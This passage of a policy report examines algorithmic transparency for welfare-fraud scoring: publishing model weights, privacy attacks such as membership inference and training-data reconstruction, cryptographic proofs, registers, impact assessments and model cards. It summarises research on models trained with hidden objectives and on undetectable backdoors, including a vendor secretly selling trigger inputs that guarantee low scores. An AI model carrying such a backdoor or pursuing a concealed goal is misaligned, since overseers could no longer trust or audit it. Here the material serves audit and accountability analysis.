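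The public thus got its fullest view of the system after the city had stopped using it. The investigation was published six years after the system was introduced, according to Feathers (2023) in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. People who faced checks during those years could not use the findings to defend themselves.

Welfare recipients who were investigated could easily tell that the system had scored them, since the city scored everyone on welfare. It was harder for them to learn whether the score, a random draw or a themed check had led to the investigation, and none of the released files contained that information. The journalists therefore asked welfare recipients to request their scores and personal data from the city under EU data protection law.

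| Item | Did the system score me? | Why was I selected? | Does it treat groups lawfully? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and list of inputs | Yes, if on welfare, but not whether the score led to a check | Possible reasons only | Showed sensitive inputs and proxies, and an unused bias test | No answer |
| Model file | No answer | Score for any set of inputs, but only an estimated rank | Showed which characteristics raise the score | No answer |
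| Training data without outcomes | No answer | Showed how few similar people the model had learned from | Showed how often real groups were flagged, but not error rates | Showed gaps, such as 52 people under 27 |
| City's performance evaluations | No answer | No answer | No error rates by group | About 50 percent better than random selection |

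## Releasing the weights: what outsiders could learn and what it would cost

Rotterdam gave its model file to a few journalists after a year of argument, while Cnaf published its coefficients online. A government could generalize Cnaf's approach by requiring authorities to publish every trained model that helps them make decisions about people. Outsiders would also need the running code and a definition of each input, or they would be no better off than the first readers of Cnaf's blacked-out program. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interests* also lists documentation and training data among the things a developer can usefully publish, but does not recommend releasing training data in every case.

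### What the weights add

Anyone with the weights and the running code can score any case, real or invented, and can search for combinations of facts that produce harsh scores without having to guess them first. This is easy with logistic regression, because an input's odds ratio stays the same whatever the other inputs are, so the worst case combines the highest ratio for each input. A tree model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible profiles, which a computer scoring a million a second would get through in 18 minutes.

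With Rotterdam's 315 inputs, nobody could try every profile. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search such spaces systematically and can sometimes prove that no harmful case exists. An auditor could use them to look for two people who differ only in sex but get different results, though the methods still don't work well on large models.

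If an authority published every version of its model, outsiders could run the same thousand invented households through last year's version and this year's, then list the households whose results changed. They could do this without the authority's help and before it used the new version to check anyone.

Outsiders cannot learn from the weights why the training data look the way they do. CNIL distinguishes three levels of openness. With the model alone, outsiders can test for bias in specific cases. If they also have the training data, they can judge whether the data are representative. If they also have a record of how the authority collected and labelled the data, they can look for bias in those methods. They would discover Town C's mistake only at the third level. The weights also don't show how the office uses the model. Cnaf's coefficients would be the same if it scored only single mothers,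 or if inspectors ignored the list.

### From one page of numbers to 14 million

At 500 numbers to a page, Cnaf's coefficients would fit on one page, Rotterdam's cut-offs and leaf values would fill about 19, and a language model's seven billion weights would fill 14 million. Outsiders would learn little from reading Rotterdam's 19 pages, so they have to run a model like that instead.

An authority can often avoid this problem when it chooses the model. Vidal and Ferry suggest that a developer can look for a simple model among the many that are about equally accurate. This is possible for a risk score based on a few dozen facts, but hardly for a system that has to write letters.

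Researchers have begun to trace what happens inside language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of a model with a more readable stand-in, whose components respond to recognizable ideas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas activated others for Austin. The model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but it explained the sum using the school method of carrying the one. The researchers got a satisfying picture of how the model worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

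Access to a large model's internals can still be useful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment supports letting outsiders do more than question a model, but it does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

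### Personal data inside a model

Weights are learned from real people's files and can reveal something about them. Someone could use membership inference to try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive, since everyone in Rotterdam's data had been investigated.

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, treat the attack as a statistical test. Suppose the attacker already has Claire's full record, including the outcome, along with records of similar people. He trains many models, about half with Claire's record and half without, and notes the probability each gives to her true outcome. Then he checks which group the authority's model more closely resembles.

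He first converts each probability p into log(p / (1 − p)), which gives the values roughly the shape of a bell curve. Suppose that the models trained on Claire's record typically give her true outcome a probability of 0.80 and the others 0.60. These become 1.39 and 0.41, and the standard deviation is 0.4 in both groups. The authority's model gives 0.82, or 1.52. The likelihood ratio is

Λ = exp([(1.52 − 0.41)² − (1.52 − 1.39)²] / (2 × 0.4²)) ≈ 45,

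so this result is about 45 times as likely if Claire's record was in the training data.

How much the attacker learns also depends on how many people might have been in the data. Researchers usually test these attacks on a pool in which half the records were in the training data. Cnaf drew its 12,000 files from roughly 14 million households, so a given household had about a 0.09 percent chance of being in the sample. A ratio of 45 would raise that probability to about 4 percent. Even a correct guess would reveal only that Cnaf had drawn the household at random.

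Niu and colleagues' attack on image-recognition networks identified between 3.4 and 13.2 percent of the training records without wrongly flagging any others. It used the model's answers, not its weights, so letting the public query a model carries much of the same risk as releasing the weights. The attacker also needed to know how the model had been trained, which published training code reveals.

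Tree models seem to be less exposed. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) attacked about 73,600 combinations of model, settings and medical data. The attack did significantly better than guessing in only 451 combinations under one strict limit on false positives, and in 97 under another. But when they compared the records the attacker was most and least sure of, the attack almost always beat chance. So an attacker can rarely be certain about one person, though many models leak a little information.

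A more ambitious attacker tries to rebuild the training data. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) does this with random forests, which combine the votes of many separately trained trees. Common software stores the number of training cases that reached each point in a tree. One tree might show that exactly two people with errors had moved and had no children, and another that exactly one person with an error had moved and was over 60. A solver then searches for a set of people that fits the counts in every tree.

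The researchers used training sets of 100 records with 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes. The attack reconstructed every record exactly from the deepest forests if each tree had been trained on the full set. If each tree had been trained on a random resample, a common default, the attack still recovered most of the data. A forest can score people without its stored counts, so an authority can delete them before release. Ferry and colleagues left open how well the attack would work without the counts.

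Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues (2025), in *TimberStrike*, recovered 73 to 96 percent of a stroke dataset from boosted trees, the kind of model Rotterdam used. However, their attacker was one of several parties training a model together, rather than an outsider with only a published file. The standard defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training, but *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) reports recovering substantial parts of the data from forests trained this way whenever their predictions were useful.

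A short table of coefficients reveals much less. According to *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025), nobody can recover the exact data if other datasets would have produced the same model. Town A's two weights show that 40 percent of the movers it checked had errors in their files, but not who those movers were or how many people the town checked.

In model inversion, an attacker tries to infer one missing fact about a person. Suppose he knows everything about Claire except whether she has a disability. He runs the model once with "yes" and once with "no", and chooses the answer that better fits her known outcome, allowing for how common disabilities are. He will often be right even if the model leaks nothing, because "no" is correct for most people. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) explains why researchers should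 compare such guesses with guesses about people who were not in the training data.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) tested attacks of this type on census and hospital data. In three of four settings, three published attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. A fourth did about as well as statistical guessing without the model. These attacks used only the model's answers. Attackers who could inspect a network's internals identified some people with a sensitive trait whom statistical guessing had missed, which is a reason to be more careful with weights than with a query page.

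Authorities can test for much of this before they publish. According to Preen and Smith, secure research facilities typically require a regression model to have at least ten more records than parameters. Cnaf's model passes easily, with 12,000 files and a few dozen coefficients. Rotterdam's model has 12,707 training records and up to 9,500 questions and leaf values. It passes if each question counts as one parameter, but fails if the question's choice of input and its cut-off count as two.

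Passing such a test does not prove a model safe. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that goes further by running simulated attacks on a model before its release. Preen and Smith also found that developers could usually avoid the riskiest training settings with almost no loss of accuracy. An authority should do this before releasing a model, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

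### Gaming

Authorities often object that people will use the weights to cheat. Cheating makes sense only if changing an input is less of a burden to a claimant than the check she avoids, and that seems true of few inputs in the French score. In the earlier example, Claire could reduce her score from about 31 percent to 23 percent by not declaring her adult son. But that would put a new false declaration in a file that inspectors might still check.

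Cnaf can now measure whether claimants exploit the 150-euro cut-off for downward income corrections. If they do, corrections of 140 euros should have become more common since January 2026, and corrections of 160 euros less common. Counting these corrections would give better evidence than the assertions both sides have relied on so far.

Some reactions to publication would help the office, for instance if late declarations raise a score and people start filing on time. To guard against unwelcome reactions, the office can keep checking some households at random, so that any household might still be visited. It could also publish each model only after retiring it, but Cnaf used its previous model for about six years, so publication would have come too late for many of the people checked in that time.

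### Vendors' secrets and security

A vendor that sells one model to twenty cities may lose much of its market if the first city publishes the weights, so future contracts would probably be more expensive. But the vendor's rights in the weights may be weaker than its rights in the code. Emanuilov and Suksi (2023), in *Open Source AI*, argue that copyright does not protect a trained model, because its numbers do not result from a person's creative choices. An EU right that protects investment in databases might still apply, and so might trade secret law as long as the weights stay secret.

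As a compromise, a vendor can use cryptography to prove that its model meets a measure of fairness without revealing the weights. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) describes a method for doing this, which took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million weights. The public would get a reliable answer to one question that somebody chose in advance, but could not use the proof to look for anything else.

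Model files also carry some security risk, because certain common formats can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. An authority should therefore choose a format that stores only numbers. Other people may also use a released model for their own purposes. For example, a landlord could score prospective tenants with a welfare fraud model. A licence can forbid this, but as CNIL notes, it won't stop someone who means harm.

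### Is this the model in use?

A citizen who downloads a model file can't tell from the file whether the office runs the same one. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, solves part of the problem. With the common SHA-256 method, it is 64 characters long. If town A changed its weight from 1.79 to 1.78, the fingerprint would be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the authority also digitally signs and dates the fingerprint, it can't quietly replace the file later or deny having published it. But neither step shows which file the office actually uses.

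Published weights make scores easy to check. The office tells Claire her score, the inputs it used and the model's fingerprint, and she or an advice centre repeats the calculation. *zkComposer* (2026) mentions this advantage of revealing weights. If the published model gives 0.31 and the score in her letter is 0.44, something is wrong. A few hundred such checks would probably expose an office using a different model, unless it sent out scores from the published model and drew up its list with another. Different computers can also round numbers slightly differently, which matters to someone right at the threshold.

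If the weights stay secret, citizens can't repeat the calculation, so the authority needs a cryptographic proof of inference. It first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules. In *NanoZK* (2026), an auditor then sends an input and receives the answer with a proof, which she checks against the commitment. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because the prover has to redo the whole calculation in a special form of arithmetic and account for every intermediate result (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

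In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 148 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for the answer itself | *zkComposer* |
| One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues |

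The last row is for Attestable, a commercial system that is faster than most people read. Speed therefore depends greatly on the method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to produce proofs in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system on a model with seven billion weights. Each check opens only a path of neurons through the network, so it can miss a change elsewhere. The proofs are also larger and contain some of the weights.

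A benefits office does not need to produce proofs in real time. A score with 17 inputs takes so little calculation that the extra computing needed to prove it should hardly matter. An office that uses a large model could prove a random sample of its answers overnight.

Vendors can also prove how they trained a model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a set of boosted trees came from a stated training method and a committed set of records, without revealing the trees or the records. With 100 trees, this took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees, so 500 trees on the same data would take about 1.5 to 4.5 hours. Even town C could produce a valid proof of this kind. The proof also convinces only the party that takes part in the exchange, so the public would have to trust whoever did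 the checking.

Even a genuine and complete model file can contain a hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest developer can build a model whose result flips in response to a small, secret change to the input. For certain kinds of network, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time, even with all the weights. A corrupt vendor could in principle sell claimants a pattern of harmless-looking entries that guarantees a low score. Such a backdoor could not be hidden in a table of 17 coefficients whose meaning everyone can read. For larger models, a proof of training would make a backdoor harder to plant, provided that the vendor did not choose the random numbers used in training.

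### Language models with downloadable weights

Some governments now run language models whose weights anyone can download from the developer. In 2025 DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, was offering public bodies Albert API, a service that runs such models, including some from Mistral and Meta, on state-controlled servers. DINUM publishes the service's own code. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration opened USAi, a service for federal agencies that offered Meta's downloadable models alongside closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A citizen therefore cannot tell from the service's name which model an official used.

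Suppose a benefits office uses a downloadable model for a chatbot that tells people whether they can claim a wage supplement. A citizen who runs the same weights at home may get a different answer, because the office's chatbot also relies on a prompt (a set of standing instructions in ordinary language) and on documents it retrieves. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer "no" whenever someone's income is unclear, many people with irregular work will hear that they don't qualify. If the chatbot retrieves an old leaflet, it may use last year's income limit.

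Settings matter too. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a number zᵢ, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and that the number for "yes" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot says "yes" 73 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of people who ask exactly the same question are told "no". At 0.2, over 99 percent are told "yes".

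Outsiders can use the open weights for general tests, such as whether the model makes more mistakes in Arabic than in French. The results may not apply to the office's chatbot if the office has trained the model further on its own letters or runs a compressed version to save money. The weights also reveal little about the instructions this office has given its chatbot, because thousands of organizations can use the same weights.

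Outsiders can again learn about such systems by reading text that people wrote. The prompt and the documents contain much of what distinguishes one office's chatbot from another's, and citizens can read them without technical training. If the office also publishes the settings and the exact version of the model, outsiders can rerun a question many times and count how often each answer appears. Publishing the prompt may help people who want to trick the chatbot, but an office that relies on a secret instruction to stop its chatbot from promising people money needs a better safeguard anyway.

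## Registers, impact assessments and model cards

An authority that will not release any part of a system can still describe it in ordinary language that anyone can read, without disclosing model weights or personal records. The description can include facts that appear in neither the code nor the model file. Town C could have exposed its mistake by writing that, among people who had moved, it checked only those it had received a tip-off about. But the office would have had to realize that this mattered, and readers would have had to believe the rest of the description.

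### The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Dutch national Algorithm Register dates from 2022. On 5 June 2026 it contained 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had contributed 69 and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any.

Authorities fill in the same standard form for every system, whether learned or rule-based. They classify the system as a high-risk AI system, an "impactful" algorithm or something else, and describe its purpose, legal basis, data and technical design, the role of humans and how risks are managed.

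Rotterdam's Algorithm Register entry for its welfare fraud model lets people work out fairly well whether the system scored them. The city explains that it calculated a score for people who were on benefits at the time and invited those with the highest scores to an interview, unless it had checked them recently. It also mentions its other ways of choosing people, so readers can see that an invitation did not necessarily come from the model.

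The entry is much less reliable on how the model worked. The city writes that the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". But the list of inputs that the city had published included psychological problems and age, and age was by far the most important input on it. The English text is an automatic translation, but a translation error is unlikely to explain the mention of age. The sentence may have been meant for a later version of the model, since the entry mixes periods. The text was last changed in July 2024, but in it the city still expects a supervisory committee to start work at the beginning of 2022.

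Rotterdam classified this model as high-risk, but the field for its impact assessment reads "Field not filled in." The entry contains no error rates and no figures on how often the model selected women, young people or migrants.

A newer entry in the Algorithm Register, Rotterdam's *Division of responsibilities amongst coaches at Thomas DUP*, last changed in June 2026, describes a rule-based program that assigns people on benefits to teams of job coaches. The fields for risk management and data are blank, although the city mentions postcode, age and residence status under technical design. Readers can't tell what the program does with residence status, for example whether refugees go to a separate team. Because people wrote this rule, the source code would answer that question better than the entry does.

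An authority may leave a field blank without having broken a rule. Rotterdam says it skipped the Dutch human rights assessment for the job coach program because it considers the program low-risk. The interior ministry, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, only recommends this assessment and has promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it will become more binding. Authorities that carry one out vary greatly in thoroughness, according to an evaluation the government sent to parliament with its *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

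Dutch public bodies have no general legal duty to register their algorithms. The Dutch data protection authority asked for one in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), pointing out that more than half of municipalities had not registered anything. Two months later, the state secretary for the interior told parliament in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that it was too early for a legal duty. He preferred to develop standards that auditors could apply, and asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries.

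Ministries have promised to register their algorithms but are behind schedule. National policy was to register all impactful systems by the end of 2025. Central government now has until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms that select people for checks, most of which count as impactful. By then, it must also mention automated risk selection in its privacy statements, but the government has not yet decided whether officials must tell people about it in individual decisions.

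Authorities may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, they may also withhold an entire risk-selection algorithm if they can justify it. The justice and asylum ministries, which counted 32 systems that they had to publish, told the Tweede Kamer that they keep internal records of any exceptions. The register may therefore contain the least information about the systems that citizens have most reason to ask about.

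### Counting what is missing

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They listed 433, of which only 5 percent were in the register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

That figure understates the register's coverage. According to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, and authorities did not have to register all of them. The register held 22 systems, according to the report, so it covered at most 18 percent of the AI systems in use. It has more than doubled since January 2025, though much of the growth comes from municipalities and the new entries include rule-based systems.

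The auditors relied on what the organisations told them and did not check whether the lists were complete. The organisations also rated the risk of their own systems and had a reason to rate it low, because the EU's AI Act imposes its strict requirements only on high-risk systems. The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk and had carried out no risk assessment for a third of them. In March 2026 the data protection authority found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

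For 35 percent of the AI systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. Some had never set goals for it. A longer form would not help, since an authority can't publish information it doesn't have.

### The Canadian and US lists

Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) explains that the register leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The Government of Canada says officials compiled this early version from existing documents, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and then asked departments to verify it.

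In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promised that the register would cover how each model was trained, how departments measured success and what they did about bias. The published table instead lists each system's name, purpose, users, developer, status, data sources and expected results. Officials could still mark the promise as kept because they had set themselves the target of publishing a basic version from existing information. The government consulted the public on improvements from January to March 2026 and planned to report on the responses in the fall.

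Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries in the register in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They found that 86 percent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public, and that about a quarter of the entries had no information about what data the system used. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller can learn from the register that Fuzzy Search exists, but hardly anything about what officers do with a flag. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name.

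Das and colleagues argue that a register shapes what people can hold the government accountable for, and that this one offers "visibility without contestability". They may read too much into some of the gaps, because officials assembled the table from documents written for other purposes, few of which would have recorded how staff interpret a score. Even so, the traveller still lacks that information.

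Several of the gaps would be easy to fill. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests linking each entry to any published impact assessment or audit, and indicating where in the process a human oversees the system.

In the United States, an executive order from 2020 requires federal agencies to keep their own inventories of how they use AI. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the April 2025 budget office memorandum that now governs agencies' use of AI, retains the annual public inventories, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. An inventory of uses helps citizens more than a list of models would. If an agency uses one language model to draft letters and to sort claims, someone whose claim is late cares only about the sorting. However, a reader has to know which agency's inventory to check.

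### How Canada scores a system's impact

Canadian departments also have to assess automated decision systems before using them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to mitigate it. Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they put the system into use, and must then publish the final version.

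Unlike some of the French rules, the directive behind the questionnaire clearly covers risk scores that lead only to a check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the directive applies to decisions to open an investigation into someone's conduct, and to systems that only produce a score for an official. A Canadian department that wanted to use town A's program would therefore need an assessment.

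Each answer earns points. The Secretariat weighted the questions by their importance, so that using personal data, for example, adds to the score, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. With invented answers for town A, the risk part might look like this:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Town A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
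| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

Town A's system scores 95 of 169 points, or 56 percent, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75, and Level IV anything higher.

The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points in total, can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Town A would need 62 points to qualify. The deduction would lower its risk score from 95 to 80.75, or 48 percent of the maximum, and move the system from Level III to Level II.

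That one point can have serious consequences. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report by Secretariat officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Level II. Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department that does all this has probably made its system safer, but it seems odd that good record-keeping can remove the requirement for a human decision. Any system with a risk score from 51 to about 59 percent could move down a level this way.

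The instructions also require departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is strict for mitigation, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it rewards ignorance about risk. A department that has never checked whether its system could harm a vulnerable group gets fewer risk points than one that has checked and found a danger.

Canada has a check that the Dutch register lacks. Qualified experts from inside or outside the government must review any system at Level II or above, and the department must publish their review or a plain summary of it. Reviewers could ask to see the evidence behind an answer. A system that scores at Level I avoids this review, so the department's own answers also determine whether anyone examines those answers.

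Towns A and B would give nearly identical answers, because the questions concern the kind of data and decision involved, not which households the weights favour. The questionnaire might reveal more about Town C than the town's code or weights would, because it covers how the department collected its data and made sure they were representative, and an honest official would have to mention the tip-offs.

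Departments had published five assessments by the third review in 2022, and 32 were online by 2026. Bitar and colleagues blame the slow start on the pandemic, on the exclusion of systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020, and possibly on departments not knowing about the rules. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone. The agencies that have completed assessments include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the veterans' department, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

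Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4 percent of 303 automated government tools (about 12) had a public assessment. This figure doesn't measure compliance, since many of those tools may not have needed an assessment if they were too old or didn't affect decisions about anyone's rights or benefits. Outsiders can't easily calculate the compliance rate because the federal register doesn't show which of its 409 systems need an assessment. Adding a column with this information would let readers see which assessments are missing.

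### Model cards

A department usually writes an impact assessment before it has any experience with a system, whereas a model card describes an existing model and reports how it performed in tests. Margaret Mitchell, who later reviewed Rotterdam's evaluation for the journalists, and eight colleagues proposed the format in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The paper suggests nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

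"Factors" are the groups and conditions that might affect the results, such as age, skin type or the camera used. Under "quantitative analyses", developers report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. One of the paper's example cards shows that a smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other people, which overall accuracy would not have shown.

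By its own account, Rotterdam never ran the bias test in its code. With such a card to fill in, the city would have had to run the test or publish the card with no results under that heading.

Developers leave some sections of model cards empty. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Many of these models are research or hobby projects, so the result does not show how a public authority would behave. But the sections on evaluation and limitations are the ones a benefit claimant would need.

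### What US agencies must request from vendors

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies what to request when they buy a large language model. Its memorandum M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so it concerns two principles, that models be truthful and that they be politically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; model, system "and/or" data cards; guidance for users; and a way to report outputs that violate these principles. The wording seems to let a vendor supply just one type of card, and Vought remarks that few vendors produce all three.

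An agency may ask for more if its planned use requires it, such as the vendor's tests for bias, the system prompts that instruct the model how to respond when information is incomplete, and any changes made by a company that resells someone else's model. But agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. This differs markedly from the 2024 memorandum that instructed agencies to share the weights of custom-developed models, although that instruction concerned models made for the government and this one covers commercial products.

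The memorandum does little for the public directly, because agencies must obtain the documents but don't have to publish them. Agencies also don't have to apply the rules to models they acquire under a free open-source licence, though they should still examine such models before use. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy issued its implementing letter under the same title in May.

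A Lawfare analysis criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. A buyer with a large contract can still demand answers, and the memorandum advises agencies to make payment conditional on compliance, but nobody has comparable leverage over an authority that writes its own register entry.

### Why a general card says little about one office

Suppose a vendor's card reports that a language model answers 95 percent of questions about benefits correctly. Behind this figure might be 96 percent for people with steady wages and 70 percent for people with irregular incomes, who account for only 5 percent of the test questions. The average is then

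0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 70 = 94.7 percent.

At a benefits office where 60 percent of questions come from people with irregular incomes, the same model would get

0.40 × 96 + 0.60 × 70 = 80.4 percent

right. The card is accurate, but it describes a different mix of people. If it gave separate results for the two groups, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended, the office could do this calculation itself.

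An office that relies on a vendor's model card assumes that its chatbot behaves like the model in the vendor's tests. But the vendor can't describe the prompt, documents and settings that the office has added. The office also decides how to use the chatbot's answers. An official who uses an answer as a first draft can correct it, but a claimant who gets a "no" directly from the chatbot may give up.

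The vendor's general card is still useful. If it warns that the model is unreliable in Arabic, an office with many Arabic-speaking claimants has good reason to test the model before using it. But only the office can write a card for its own chatbot, and it has to run its own tests to do so.

### A card for a fraud score

A fraud score avoids some of these problems when the office that uses it also supplied the training records. The table below is a draft card that would address the four questions citizens ask, with entries for towns A and C. For both towns, we assume that one household in five moved last year, and that immigrants make up a fifth of households but three fifths of the movers.

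| Question | Entry on the card | Town A | Town C | Needs results of checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system score me? | Whom it scores | Every household on benefits | Every household on benefits | No |
| Why was I selected? | Inputs, effects and threshold | Moved last year, odds ratio 6, score above 0.25 | Moved last year, odds ratio 6, score above 0.25 | No |
| Does it treat groups lawfully? | Share selected | 60% of immigrants, 10% of others | 60% of immigrants, 10% of others | No |
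| Does it treat groups lawfully? | False positives among those selected | 60% in both groups | 90% in both groups | Yes |
| Does it work? | How the office chose its training cases | At random | Movers after tip-offs, others at random | No |
| Does it work? | Errors per 100 selected households | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Does it work? | Errors per 100 households drawn at random | 16 | 10 | Yes |

The office can fill in four of the seven entries on the day it starts using the system. It knows whom it scores, and it can find the share selected in each group by running the model once on its current files, if it records or can estimate who is an immigrant. The other three entries require inspectors to check households and record what they find.

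Of the four early entries, only the one on training cases differs between the town whose score works and the town whose score is useless. An official who saw nothing wrong with the tip-offs might well write "past checks" in that entry. Even then, the entries based on new checks would expose the problem.

Town C must not fill in those entries from its old records, because its score would then look just as good as town A's. A model card should therefore give the date and source of each result and show whether the office obtained it from new checks.

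Claire could learn from the card whether households like hers are scored and which facts matter, but not which facts the office has on file for her. She would need her own record for that, and a public document can't contain it.

### Unchecked descriptions

Das and colleagues warn that registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". Rotterdam's statement about age supports a harsher criticism, because someone who read only the register would come away with a false belief about the model's most important input and would have been better off not reading the statement. Others can spot the mistake only because the city had separately released its list of inputs.

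Another objection, which seems weaker, is that few citizens are likely to read these documents, since most have no reason to look up a system until it affects them. But according to the Dutch state secretary, authorities, regulators and researchers increasingly use that country's register too. Das and colleagues could count what was missing from Canada's register only because the government had put all 409 systems in one table. A newspaper article based on a register can also reach people who will never visit it.

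The strongest argument for registers is that people can't ask about a system they have never heard of, a problem that even members of New York's task force complained about. Someone who wants a model file first has to know that the model exists and which office has it. An entry with a name, a purpose and a contact address tells them this, so authorities have little excuse for waiting until they can complete the whole form.

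Even an empty field can be useful, because a city councillor who sees "High-Risk AI-system" above a blank impact assessment knows what to ask at the next meeting. A false statement can be useful too, because a claimant can compare it with other evidence and hold the authority to what it wrote. But claimants rarely have that evidence, so someone with access to the system itself usually has to make the comparison, as the Dutch Court of Audit did when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022.

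## Access for auditors and courts

An authority that will not publish its model can still let auditors, inspectors or experts in a lawsuit examine it and report to the public. Rotterdam offered journalists this kind of access and then backed out, and Amsterdam later ran journalists' tests on its own data. Limited access keeps the weights from claimants who might use them to game the system, and the records of past cases stay inside the authority. But the examiners depend on what the authority shows them, and the public has to rely on their reports.

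### What each kind of access can find

With black-box access, an auditor sends in cases and reads the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "outside-the-box" for access to the training data, documentation, internal test results and source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds logs and other records of the organization. For a benefits office, these records would include the instructions it gives its inspectors.

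| Fault | Sending in cases | Inspecting weights | Seeing data, records and staff practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program flags movers and spares everyone else | Two cases are enough | Visible in w₁ | Visible in past selections |
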